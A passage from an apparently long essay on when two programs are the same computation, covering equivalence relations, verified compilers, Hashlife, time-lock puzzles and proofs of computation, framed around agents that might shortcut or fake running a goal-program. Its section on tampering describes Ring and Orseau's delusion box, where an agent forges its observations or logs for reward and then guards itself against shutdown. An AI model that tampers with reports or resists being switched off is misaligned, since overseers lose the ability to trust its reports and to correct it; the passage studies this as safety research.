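The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich defined a stricter relation in 2000. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) restates his definition: two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same set of states, can start in the same ones, and share a transition function, which is the rule that gives the next state for each state. This relation ignores how a program carries out a step. A version of the small program that looks up the successor of x in a seven-line table is behaviourally equivalent to the original. If the table left out the unused line for 3, the two programs would not be behaviourally equivalent.

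| Change to the small program | Same text | Behaviourally equivalent | Bisimilar, with x visible | Extensionally equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a comment | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Look up successors in a seven-line table | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rename x to y | no | no | yes | yes |
| Count down instead of up | no | no | yes | yes |
| Play back a recording of all the values of x | no | no | yes | yes |
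| Take two steps at a time | no | no | no | yes |
| Print 5 at once | no | no | no | yes |

Behavioural equivalence is too strict because renaming x gives the program a different set of states. Bisimulation, however, is too lenient to rule out recordings. When neither machine ever has a choice of next step, the two are bisimilar if their visible values match from start to finish, and a tape of a million and one numbers meets that condition. An agent whose goal used bisimulation would therefore accept a replay as a faithful run, much as a rock counts as computing under the simple mapping account.

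Blass and colleagues give another example of behaviourally equivalent programs that do very different amounts of work. One program follows a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question, so it looks up only six answers to reach a result. A second program looks up all 63 answers and finds the result in a table with a row for each of the 2⁶³ combinations. If the whole search counts as one step, the two programs have the same transition function and are behaviourally equivalent. Blass and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who cares which answers a program looked up should add variables to the state that record it. The programs are then no longer equivalent.

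### Euclid's algorithm and the exam papers

Behavioural equivalence is exact, but few people would call it the ordinary meaning of "the same algorithm". The logician Richard Shore had asked for a formal definition of that ordinary meaning, which allows two programs in different languages to express the same algorithm and two others to compute the same function by different algorithms. He listed the problem as "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass and colleagues argue that it can't be solved, because no equivalence relation on programs fits the way people use "the same algorithm". They consider only programs that proceed in definite steps with a limited amount of work in each, but if no relation works for those, none will work for a larger class that includes them.

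Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The version in most textbooks replaces the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller one, and repeats this until the division leaves no remainder. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger again and again. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple instead of the remainder, so that 14 is 1 away from a multiple of 5 and not 4. For the numbers 5 and 14 the three versions go through these pairs before they give the answer 1:

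| Version | Pairs of numbers |
|---|---|
| Division | (5, 14), (4, 5), (1, 4) |
| Subtraction | (5, 14), (5, 9), (5, 4), (1, 4), (1, 3), (1, 2), (1, 1) |
| Nearest multiple | (5, 14), (1, 5) |

The division and nearest-multiple versions have no pair in common after the first, yet mathematicians call all three Euclid's algorithm. One can also argue that they differ, since subtraction is slower and a child who can subtract but not divide can carry it out. Translating them all into programs for the simplest possible machine would not settle the question, because the answer would depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the subtraction and division versions become the same program.

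Whether two programs are the same computation also depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose that program Q turns one string of characters into another, and program P takes the second string as its input. We can combine them by running Q once and storing its whole output, or by running Q from the beginning each time P needs a character and keeping only that character. If P and Q each need little memory and take time proportional to the length of their input, the first combination is fast but may need a lot of memory, while the second needs little memory but may take time proportional to the square of the length. A programmer with time and memory to spare might ignore the difference, but an agent that wants Q run exactly once could not, because the second combination may run Q thousands of times.

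Blass and colleagues' last argument that "the same algorithm" is not an equivalence relation relies on a chain of small changes. Blass sorts exam papers alphabetically by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by eye and merging the piles in pairs. Forty papers would make eight piles of five. Few people would say that using slightly larger piles makes it a different algorithm. But with one paper in each pile the method is pure mergesort, and with all forty in one pile it is insertion sort, which textbooks treat as a different algorithm. Equivalence relations are transitive, so if "the same algorithm" were one, mergesort and insertion sort would be the same algorithm.

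The small program has a chain like this too. Let Pₘ be the version that covers the first m steps with one combined rule and takes the rest one at a time. P₁ is the small program. P₂ skips one state out of more than a million, P₃ skips one more, and P₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ goes straight from 0 to 5. Any choice of where in the chain the agent stops running its program would be hard to defend.

Most of this need not stop the builders of an agent. They need a standard for only one purpose, and they can choose an arbitrary cutoff in the chain as long as it is exact. For example, they could require every pair ⟨x, k⟩ to occur, which already excludes P₂. But a run would then fail if a compiler combined the arithmetic of two steps anywhere in it, even though the builders might not have minded that change.

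### Lists of permitted rewrites

In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) also treats an algorithm as a class of programs, but does not try to capture everyone's use of the word. Yanofsky calls whether two programs are essentially the same "really a subjective decision", and proposes choosing a list of rewrites that most people would accept and seeing what follows from them. The proposal covers only programs whose loops run a number of times fixed before they start. The allowed rewrites include changing the order of two unrelated processes, splitting a loop that does two unrelated jobs into two loops, and taking one round out of a loop and writing it separately. Yanofsky says that mergesort and insertion sort are still different algorithms under the full list.

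The small program can be written in this language, but the rewrites remove more of it than its builders would want. They include the two equations that define a loop: zero rounds leave the starting value as it is, and n + 1 rounds are the same as n rounds followed by one more. Since the small program has a fixed starting value and a fixed number of rounds, someone can unroll its loop into a million separate steps and work them out in order until only the number 5 remains. The list of rewrites permits every step of this, so the small program and "print 5" express the same algorithm. This doesn't happen to a sorting program whose input is unknown, because there is nothing to work out until it receives its input.

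Another of Yanofsky's rules allows the second of two things a program does side by side to be removed if the program ignores its result. This seems harmless for programs that exist to compute something, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that wanted the second thing to happen.

In *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, Bergstra and Middelburg (2014) argue that disagreement about when two programs are the same is weak evidence that no useful definition of sameness exists, because people are bound to disagree until they have a precise one. They propose a definition for a very simple language whose instructions can only set a bit, read a bit, jump forward or stop, and they don't claim that it completely captures the ordinary notion. Two programs count as the same if they behave identically when run, or if one can be turned into the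 other through three kinds of change: storing intermediate results in different bits, exchanging the roles of 0 and 1 in such a bit, and swapping two successive instructions when their order never matters. Bergstra and Middelburg prove that equivalent programs compute the same function in the same number of steps.

Without backward jumps there are no loops, so the small program would have to list all its million rounds and store x in three bits. Its builders could write 4 as 011 instead of 100, or move x to other bits, and it would remain the same program. The shortcuts take fewer steps, so none of them would count as the same program. Bergstra and Middelburg say they are unsure about instructions that can't affect the result, such as setting a spare bit just before the program stops. Their relation doesn't allow removing such an instruction, because that would change the number of steps.

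This relation fits a trace goal better than the others considered so far, but it can't by itself connect a program with its compiled form, which usually takes many machine steps for each step of the original. Dowek (2023), in *Execution traces and reduction sequences*, addresses differences of this kind. Dowek treats an algorithm as a set of execution traces, one for each input if the program is deterministic. Given 12, a program that halves a number until it is odd has the trace 12, 6, 3 if only the halvings count as steps. If checking the number and going round the loop also count, the trace is 12, 12, 12, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3. Dowek calls the shorter trace a "speed up" of the longer one, because it starts and ends in the same place and never leaves out more than a fixed number of states in a row. The program expresses both algorithms, one for each way of counting steps.

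Dowek's limit on omissions is useful for programs with many inputs because the same limit must hold for all of them. A method that skips more and more states as the inputs get larger will eventually exceed any fixed limit. The small program has only one trace, so a limit of 999,999 omitted states would allow a jump from its first state to its last. As with the limits on mappings, the builders would have to write a specific number into the goal, such as no more than ten omitted states in a row.

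### A distance between programs

Instead of asking for a yes or a no, one could ask how far apart two programs are. Doubrovinski defines a distance between programs that compute the same function, based on the rewrites that lead from one to the other. A permitted rewrite, which Doubrovinski calls an interpreter, is a procedure that accepts any program whatever, always finishes, and always returns a program that computes the same function. Its complexity K is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. For programs i and j,

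d(i, j) = the smallest possible value of max(K(s₁), …, K(sₙ)),

where s₁, …, sₙ ranges over all chains of permitted rewrites that turn i into j. The distance is thus the complexity of the hardest rewrite in the easiest chain. Renaming a variable or deleting a comment takes a simple rule, so it moves a program only a short way.

Only the hardest rewrite in a chain counts towards the distance, so adding more easy rewrites doesn't increase it. If program i is within distance c of j, and j is within c of a third program, then i is within c of the third. "Within distance c" is therefore an equivalence relation, apart from a small constant added by reversing a rewrite. This deals with the problem of the exam papers, though perhaps not in the way one would hope, because the two ends of any chain of easy rewrites are close together.

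Such a distance may be large, because Doubrovinski requires a permitted rewrite to preserve the meaning of every program, not just the one at hand. In a language where a program has two halves and a switch that determines which half runs, someone could start with i in the active half, copy j into the inactive half one character at a time, and then flip the switch. These rewrites all seem trivial, but flipping the switch is safe only when both halves compute the same function, and no procedure can check that in general. A rewrite that flips it safely for this pair therefore has to contain some information about the pair, and for complicated programs it may need a lot.

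Doubrovinski proves that every function has programs that are arbitrarily far apart. Suppose instead that all the programs for some function lay within a distance C of one another. Only finitely many rewrites have complexity C or less. A computer could therefore list all the programs that compute the function by starting from one of them and applying these rewrites in every possible order. But a strengthened form of Rice's theorem implies that no computer can produce such a list.

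Doubrovinski also proves that, for functions that give a result for infinitely many inputs, a computer can't approximate the distance to within a constant or a constant factor, even with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will stop. The proof starts from one fixed program for the function and constructs another for each program e. The constructed program is close to the fixed one if e stops on every input, and far from it otherwise. Estimating the distance would therefore reveal whether e stops on every input, which a halting oracle isn't enough to determine. A stronger oracle, which answers questions about computers that have a halting oracle, would be enough to compute the distance exactly.

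So an agent told to accept any program within distance c of the original couldn't apply this rule in every case. It could sometimes prove that two programs are close by producing a chain of simple rewrites and proving that each is permitted, but it would have no general way to tell that two programs are far apart.

A goal-program with fixed data has a worse problem, because the distance from the program to its own answer is small. Consider a rule that looks for programs whose text plainly ignores the input and runs each for up to a trillion steps. If a program prints a result and stops in that time, the rule replaces it with one that prints the result at once. Otherwise, the rule leaves it alone. The rule always finishes and never changes what a program computes, so it is a permitted rewrite. It is also short, containing little more than a way of running programs and the number one trillion,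 and raising the limit to 10¹⁰⁰ would barely lengthen it. The rule turns the small program into "print 5", and it would do the same to a million-line program that needs no input and stops in time. A value of c large enough to permit the usual work of an optimizing compiler would probably permit this rule too.

Doubrovinski's distance measures how much information it takes to get from one program to another while preserving the output. It may be a good measure of how different two ideas for solving a problem are, but it doesn't measure how much of a run someone has left out.

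### What a verified compiler preserves

Compiler writers have had to settle on a standard for when a rewritten program is still the same, because every optimization is a rewrite that someone will rely on. Xavier Leroy's 2009 paper *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of the language C into code for a processor common in aircraft. CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, this means that whenever the compiler finishes without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the compiled code is one of the possible observable behaviours of the source program.

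A program's observable behaviour here consists of whether it stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong", for example by reading beyond the end of an array, and the list of input and output operations it performs. Leroy considered requiring the source and the compiled code to have exactly the same possible behaviours, but this was too strict. C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so a compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also remove a division whose result the program never uses. If the program would have divided by zero there, the source goes wrong but the compiled code doesn't. CompCert's theorem therefore covers only source programs that cannot go wrong.

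CompCert works in 14 passes, and the proof for the whole compiler combines the proofs for each pass. This works because every pass preserves the same observable behaviour, so small changes can't add up to a forbidden one. Leroy also describes another method that would suit an agent, in which an untrusted program translates the source and a checker that has been proven correct accepts the result only if it can establish that the two match. Because equivalence is undecidable in general, such a checker will sometimes reject a correct translation, but the agent could then try another.

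Ordinary compilers have no such proof, and they make mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested them with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from a valid program at least once. In CompCert they found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed these, about six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no more wrong code. Csmith's programs finish by printing a checksum of their variables, so the test detects a wrong result but not a missing step, and a compiler that replaced the small program's loop with "print 5" would pass.

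Someone can also deliberately build a compiler that changes what a program does. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that detects when it is compiling the system's login program and adds a secret password. When it compiles a compiler, it adds both tricks to the new one. The programmer can then delete the tricks from the source code, and every later version will still contain them. Someone could use the same method to make a compiler detect a goal-program and replace it with one that takes less computation. Reading the source code of either the compiler or the goal-program would not reveal the substitution.

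David A. Wheeler's countermeasure uses a second compiler from an independent source. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The tester also compiles that source code with the suspect compiler. If neither compiler contains a trick and each always produces the same output from the same input, the two final results should be identical bit for bit. The check can miss a trick that both compilers contain. Even a successful check would show only that the suspect compiler matches its source code, which may openly allow it to remove loops.

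### Deleting a simulation that prints nothing

Suppose that the goal-program simulates a hundred years in the life of a village. Its builders value the villagers' lives, not information about them, so the program prints nothing. It takes no input, never goes wrong and eventually stops. A program with no instructions has the same observable behaviour, so a compiler could delete the whole simulation and still satisfy CompCert's theorem, just as it can remove a division whose result is never used. The version of CompCert that Leroy described had only a few modest optimizations and would probably have left the village in place. If the simulation were meant to run forever, a compiler could replace it with an empty infinite loop and still satisfy the theorem.

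The builders could have the program print how many villagers are alive at the end. The compiler would then have to preserve this number, but it could still remove the weather if the weather never affected anyone's survival. It also wouldn't have to simulate anything if it could work out the number another way.

They could go further and print every state. If the small program printed x after each step, the compiled code would have to produce a million numbers in the right order, and "print 5" would no longer be enough. But code that printed 1, 4, 6, 5, 2, 0 over and over would have the same observable behaviour without ever multiplying by 3. This is the same as the recording described earlier, except that the recorded states are now printed.

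To rule it out, the goal has to make the steps observable, not just the values they leave behind. One way is to apply the definition of behavioural equivalence to the compiled code at the points where each step begins and ends. At those points, one should be able to read off a state ⟨x, k⟩, and the code should take every such state to the correct next state, including states the run never reaches. Code that prints a fixed cycle fails this test for the same reason as the memory cell driven from outside. A compiler may still rename variables and move them around in memory, provided the goal also specifies how to find x and k afterwards.

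The compiler may replace whatever happens within a step with anything that gives the same next state, so it may still use the seven-line table. Builders who care about the multiplication have to make it a separate step and add the value of 3x to the state. In the village, they would likewise have to decide whether a step is a day, a conversation or the firing of a single simulated nerve cell.

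## Shortcuts, and what can be proved about a run: from 2008

An agent with a trace goal gains nothing from shortcuts. But builders who try to write a trace goal may instead write an output goal or a goal about a log. Whether the agent then runs the program depends on whether it can find an easier way to produce the output or the log. Anyone who wants evidence that a program has run also has to know which shortcuts the evidence rules out.

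### Better algorithms, stored results and approximations

Jumping straight from 0 to 5 is a better algorithm because it gets the small program's output, and even its final state, with a few dozen operations instead of a million.

A program can also skip steps by reusing results it has stored. The best-known example is Hashlife, which Bill Gosper published in 1984 for the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next generation if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. An ordinary program updates every cell in every generation.

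Hashlife works on square blocks instead. A change can spread by only one cell per generation, so an 8 × 8 block determines its central 4 × 4 square two generations later. To find that square, Hashlife first computes the central 2 × 2 square of each of nine overlapping 4 × 4 blocks after one generation. The nine results form a 6 × 6 area. Hashlife divides this into four overlapping 4 × 4 blocks, advances each by one more generation in the same way, and stores the resulting 4 × 4 square. If the same 8 × 8 block turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, Hashlife looks up the stored result. The same method moves a 16 × 16 block forward four generations and a 32 × 32 block eight, so doubling the block's width doubles the jump. Hashlife can advance very repetitive patterns by billions of generations in seconds.

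Hashlife's final grid is exactly right, but most of the generations in between never exist as a complete grid. Unlike the seven-line table of successors, which also stores results but saves work only within a step, Hashlife skips steps. If the simulated village ran on something like Hashlife, the program would compute two identical quiet afternoons in two identical houses only once, and the builders would have to decide whether the second household's afternoon had happened.

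An agent has more reason to approximate when its goal tolerates some error. Suppose the small program printed the average of the first million values of x instead of the last value. The exact answer is 2.999999. The first thousand values average 2.999, so an agent that had to be right to two decimal places could stop after a thousandth of the work. In a simulation of a village, the same tolerance might let the agent simulate ten villagers carefully and estimate the rest.

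### Tampering with the report

The remaining way for the agent to avoid the work is to tamper with whatever mechanism reports that the run took place. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this with an imaginary device they called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes first passes through the box, which changes nothing until the agent programs it to.

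Suppose a monitor watches the office computer and sends the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at each moment, depending on how well the run is going. Let P be the probability, in the agent's view, that it has a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one. If it programs the box to show a constant reward of 1, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P · r + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The box is better once

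P > 1 / (2 − r).

If hardware faults limit r to 0.9, the agent uses the box once it is about 91% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sure enough.

An agent can choose to use the box even without a reward signal. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose utility is 1 when its observations meet some condition, with the value halving for every moment it has to wait. If the condition is that a camera shows a printed 5, and the run takes a million moments, the agent will try to use the box even if it thinks it almost certainly doesn't have one. Requiring a million separate log entries would remove the box's speed advantage, but forging the entries would still be safer than relying on hardware that can fail. A third agent, which wants to predict its observations correctly, uses the box to make them predictable.

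Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment leaves the box alone, because its own forgeries can't teach it anything. Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, not complete proofs. They also argue that if the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent with a box behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. So an agent that had forged its log might still guard the office afterwards rather than switch itself off.

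Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the trouble comes from defining utility on what the agent observes. In his scheme, the agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. Its utility then depends on z, the sequence of internal states that the modelled environment goes through:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all possible z.

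Hibbard's example has three hidden bits that change by a fixed rule, except that one of them breaks the rule 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the bits and has to match the third, which it can only infer. It can also replace what it sees with any values it chooses. If it did, it would lose track of the errors and guess the third bit less accurately. That would lower its expected utility by its own model, so it leaves its observations unaltered.

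This example shows that some agents avoid the box, but Hibbard doesn't claim to prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned the correct model gains nothing from further observation. The small program is deterministic, but a bit can flip in the office computer, so an agent with a goal about the run still has a reason to watch it honestly. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed a different remedy for agents that learn from rewards. The agent treats the reward as evidence about its utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper with the reward.

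Hibbard's reply also requires the builders to write a specification that the agent can match to some structure in a model it hasn't learned yet, and the match may fail. For a goal-program, the specification has to pick out the parts of the modelled world that run the program. This raises the old question about the rock and the watch, which is what counts as running a program. An agent whose criterion is too lax can count a rock as running its program, and so treat its goal as met, even if it observes the world with perfect accuracy.

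### When shortcuts must exist

If a program with fixed data eventually prints something and stops, a shortcut always exists, namely a program that prints the same output immediately, so no theorem can rule one out. A theorem might show that finding the shortcut takes at least as much computation as the run, but results in complexity theory are mostly about problems with infinitely many inputs.

The time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965) guarantees that some such problems have no large shortcut. The proof constructs one, the problem solved by a program D that takes the text of any program p, runs p on its own text for up to f(n) steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite of p's answer. Suppose a much faster program Q always agreed with D. Given the text of Q, D would have time to finish running Q and would then give the opposite answer,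 so the two would disagree. Running one program inside another takes a little extra time, so the theorem does not rule out a speedup by roughly a logarithmic factor.

By contrast, Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 shows that for any speedup, however large, there is a problem for which every program can be beaten by that much on all but finitely many inputs. For example, there is a problem where any program that takes T steps can be replaced on those inputs by one that takes about log T, which can itself be replaced in the same way. An agent that wanted the answers to such a problem in as few steps as possible would never have a best method. Blum proved in 1971 that no general procedure can turn a program into one of these faster ones, so they may be of no use to anybody. The problems are also artificial, and the one input the agent cares about may be among the exceptions.

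### Hardness that nobody has proved

Builders who can only specify a goal in terms of the program's output might hope to choose a program whose computation is so hard to shorten that the agent runs it anyway. This would usually rely on an unproved assumption about hardness, and a famous assumption of this kind failed in October 2026.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above 0. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The exponent is at most a constant times n log log n / √(log n), according to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential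 Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an Anthropic model found on 16 October with no human input.

People had trusted hypotheses like this largely because nobody had refuted them. Bill Gasarch, the blog's other author, listed the reasons for believing two similar conjectures in a document he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, though he added that this was not mathematical evidence. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had conceded that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. One of his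 examples was a stronger form of the hypothesis, so refuting the hypothesis refuted that example too.

The refutation doesn't give an agent a usable shortcut. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The refutation also gives nothing new for many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. A goal-program that tried every setting of a hundred variables was already easy to cut short, because ordinary SAT solvers use each contradiction they find to rule out many settings at once. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these solvers.

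The same autumn produced a rare proof that a shortcut has limits. The school method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications. In October OpenAI brought the exponent down to 2.25, and in November it proved that a circuit that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the school method. But no such proof exists for circuits that work on individual bits, as real computers do (Computational Complexity, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, 2026). So an agent might still find a way around the bound.

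### Squaring a number ten times

Repeated squaring appears to have a shortcut that only one person can use. For example, a computation might start with 2 and repeat one step ten times, squaring the current value and keeping the remainder after division by 77. The values, including the starting 2, are 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰, which is 2¹⁰²⁴. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. By Euler's theorem, if a number shares no factor with 77, adding 60 to its exponent doesn't change the remainder on division by 77. Since 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, 2¹⁰²⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2⁴, which is 16.

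In the small program, two steps combine into a rule no longer than the original, because its coefficients are remainders modulo 7. Combining squarings gives x², x⁴, x¹⁶ and so on, and the exponent soon has too many digits to write down. Only someone who knows the 60 can reduce the exponent. With a modulus of 77, one could also notice that the values repeat every four squarings, but if the modulus is the product of two large, well-chosen primes, the cycle is far too long to find.

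Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner turned this into a "time-lock puzzle" in 1996. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes the design. The creator multiplies two secret primes to get n, chooses a number of squarings t, and uses the shortcut to compute w, the remainder when 2 to the power 2ᵗ is divided by n. The creator then combines w with a message bit by bit and publishes the result along with n and t. Everyone else has to find w by squaring t times. Rivest set one such puzzle, LCS35, in April 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and intended it to take 35 years.

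The puzzle required about 80 trillion squarings. In a 2019 talk, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest said he had allowed for 94.6 billion in the first year. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 850 years, so the plan relied on computers getting much faster, which they did sooner than he expected. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months on an ordinary desktop processor, averaging about 780,000 squarings a second. A team led by Simon Peffers finished on 10 May after only two months, using a reprogrammable chip and a new way of squaring. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* quotes Rivest's view that the 80 trillion squarings still had to be done, but each one took far fewer resources than before.

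Both solvers would have satisfied a trace goal, because each carried out all the puzzle's steps in order. Rivest, who knew the primes, could get the same w with a few thousand multiplications. The right answer is therefore evidence of 80 trillion squarings only if it didn't come from Rivest or someone else who had learned the primes. Even outsiders may have a shortcut, since doing the squarings one after another is necessary only as far as anyone knows (Schmeh, 2019).

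### Proofs that the output is right

Computer scientists have several ways to check a computation without repeating it. A prover does the computation and a verifier checks it. The verifier might want to know that the output is right, that the prover held a complete list of states that obeys the program's rules, or that time has passed.

| Check | Output is right | Prover held a valid trace | Time has passed |
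|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | yes | no | no |
| Refereed delegation | if one worker is honest | no | no |
| Rational proof | if the prover only wants the payment | no | no |
| Succinct proof of a trace | yes | yes, with a proof of knowledge | only if the program has no shortcut |
| Verifiable delay function | yes | no | if nobody has a shortcut |

In volunteer computing, a project may send each task to several people and assume that most of them answer correctly. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes a check that needs only one prover and assumes nothing about that prover's honesty or computing power. It treats the computation as a circuit of gates arranged in layers. The prover announces the output, and the verifier asks a random question whose answer depends on a whole layer of gate values. Each answer leads to a claim about the layer below.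 A prover that starts with a wrong output must make a false claim about every layer, unless a random question happens to lead from a false claim to a true one. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier can check directly.

A prover with the right output can always convince the verifier, and one with a wrong output succeeds with probability at most 1/2. Forty independent repetitions reduce that probability to less than one in a trillion. For a circuit with d layers and an input of length n, the verifier's running time is about n + d, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the circuit. The prover's running time is polynomial in the circuit's size.

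The method works best on wide, shallow circuits, where many gates can work at the same time. Each step of the small program needs the one before, so a direct translation has at least a million layers, and checking the proof would take the verifier at least as much work as running the program. The doubling trick gives a circuit with far fewer layers, and its proof would be quick to check, but it would be a proof about the shortcut. With either circuit, the theorem guarantees only that the circuit produces the stated output, not that the prover got its answers in any particular way.

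Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed refereed delegation in 2011 for a client with at least two workers, one of whom is honest. If two workers run a million-step program and both report 5, the client accepts that answer. If one reports 5 and the other 2, the client asks each for its state after 500,000 steps. If the states match, the dispute is in the second half of the run, and otherwise it's in the first. About twenty such questions narrow it down to a single step, which the client carries out itself to see which worker is right. In practice the workers send short fingerprints of their states, so the client doesn't have to read the full states.

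This procedure uses the program's intermediate states only when the workers disagree. Two workers who both divide a million by 6 will agree on 5, so nobody will ask them for intermediate states. Even in a dispute, a worker who knows the cycle can give the correct state at any step. "Honest" here means only that the worker's answers are correct.

In *Rational proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) relied on the prover's self-interest instead of its honesty. The verifier pays the prover an amount that depends on their exchange, set so that the prover's expected payment is highest when the verifier learns the right answer. Suppose the task is to count how many settings of three true-or-false variables satisfy a formula, and the true answer is 5 out of 8. The prover reports a fraction p. The verifier tries one random setting, writes b = 1 if it satisfies the formula and b = 0 if not, and pays 1 − (b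 − p)². A prover who reports 5/8 can expect 49/64, and any other answer lowers the expected payment. Reporting 4/8, for example, gives an expected 48/64.

The prover sends only one number, and the verifier tests one setting. The weakness is that the incentive to be exact is tiny. With thirty variables, being wrong by one costs the prover about 10⁻¹⁸ of the maximum payment, which wouldn't cover the electricity for finding the exact count. An agent that cared about both the payment and its costs would estimate the count instead. An agent with a trace goal would care about the payment only as money to spend on running its program.

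### Proofs that someone held the trace

A succinct proof of a trace comes closer to what the builders want. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed the basic method in the 1990s. As Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, Kilian's prover writes out a long proof that the computation is correct, structured so that a few random spot checks would expose an error. The prover then compresses this proof into a short fingerprint, which commits the prover to the contents before the verifier reveals which spots it will check. Micali removed the need for the two to exchange messages by using a hash function, which produces such fingerprints, to choose the spots.

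Many modern systems apply this to a table of the program's states. For the small program, the table has 1,000,001 rows with a column for x, a column for k and a column for q, the whole number of sevens removed in that step. The rules are:

- The first row has x = 0 and k = 0.
- From each row to the next, k goes up by 1 and the new x is 3x + 1 − 7q.
- Every x is between 0 and 6.
- The last row has k = 1,000,000 and x = 5.

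The prover turns each column into a polynomial, a formula whose values at a million and one chosen points are the entries in that column. The rules become equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of limited degree can agree at only a limited number of points, so one wrong entry makes the equations fail almost everywhere in a large enough range. The verifier almost certainly catches the error by testing a few random points. The prover must send fingerprints of the polynomials before the verifier picks those points, so that it can't adjust the polynomials to pass the test.

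A deterministic program with fixed input has exactly one trace, whether or not anyone runs it, so proving that a valid trace exists adds nothing to proving the output. A proof of knowledge is useful because it guarantees that a procedure able to question the prover repeatedly could reconstruct the table recording the trace from its answers, which means the prover had the table. Unlike the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues, this one usually depends on limits to the prover's computing power, because a prover that could find two tables with the same fingerprint could cheat.

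An agent can have the table without having run the program. It can fill in the x column by copying 0, 1, 4, 6, 5, 2 until it reaches the end, and the q column repeats in the same way. The proof will be valid, but it will certify a recording in which no state causes the next. If nobody can get a program's later states except from its earlier ones, filling in the table requires computing the steps in order, so the proof is good evidence of a run. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on the same unproved hardness assumption as before.

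A proof doesn't show when or how often the program ran, either. An agent that kept its table could produce a new proof every day without running the program again.

Making such a proof usually takes more computation than running the program, because the prover has to fill in the whole table and then turn it into polynomials and fingerprints. An agent that wanted as many runs as possible would therefore have a reason not to prove any of them.

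### Proofs that time has passed

Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined verifiable delay functions in 2018. Computing such a function takes a set number of steps in sequence, however many processors work on it, but anyone can check the result quickly. MIT CSAIL's announcement calls LCS35 a verifiable delay function, which is imprecise because the puzzle came with no quick way for an outsider to check a claimed value of w.

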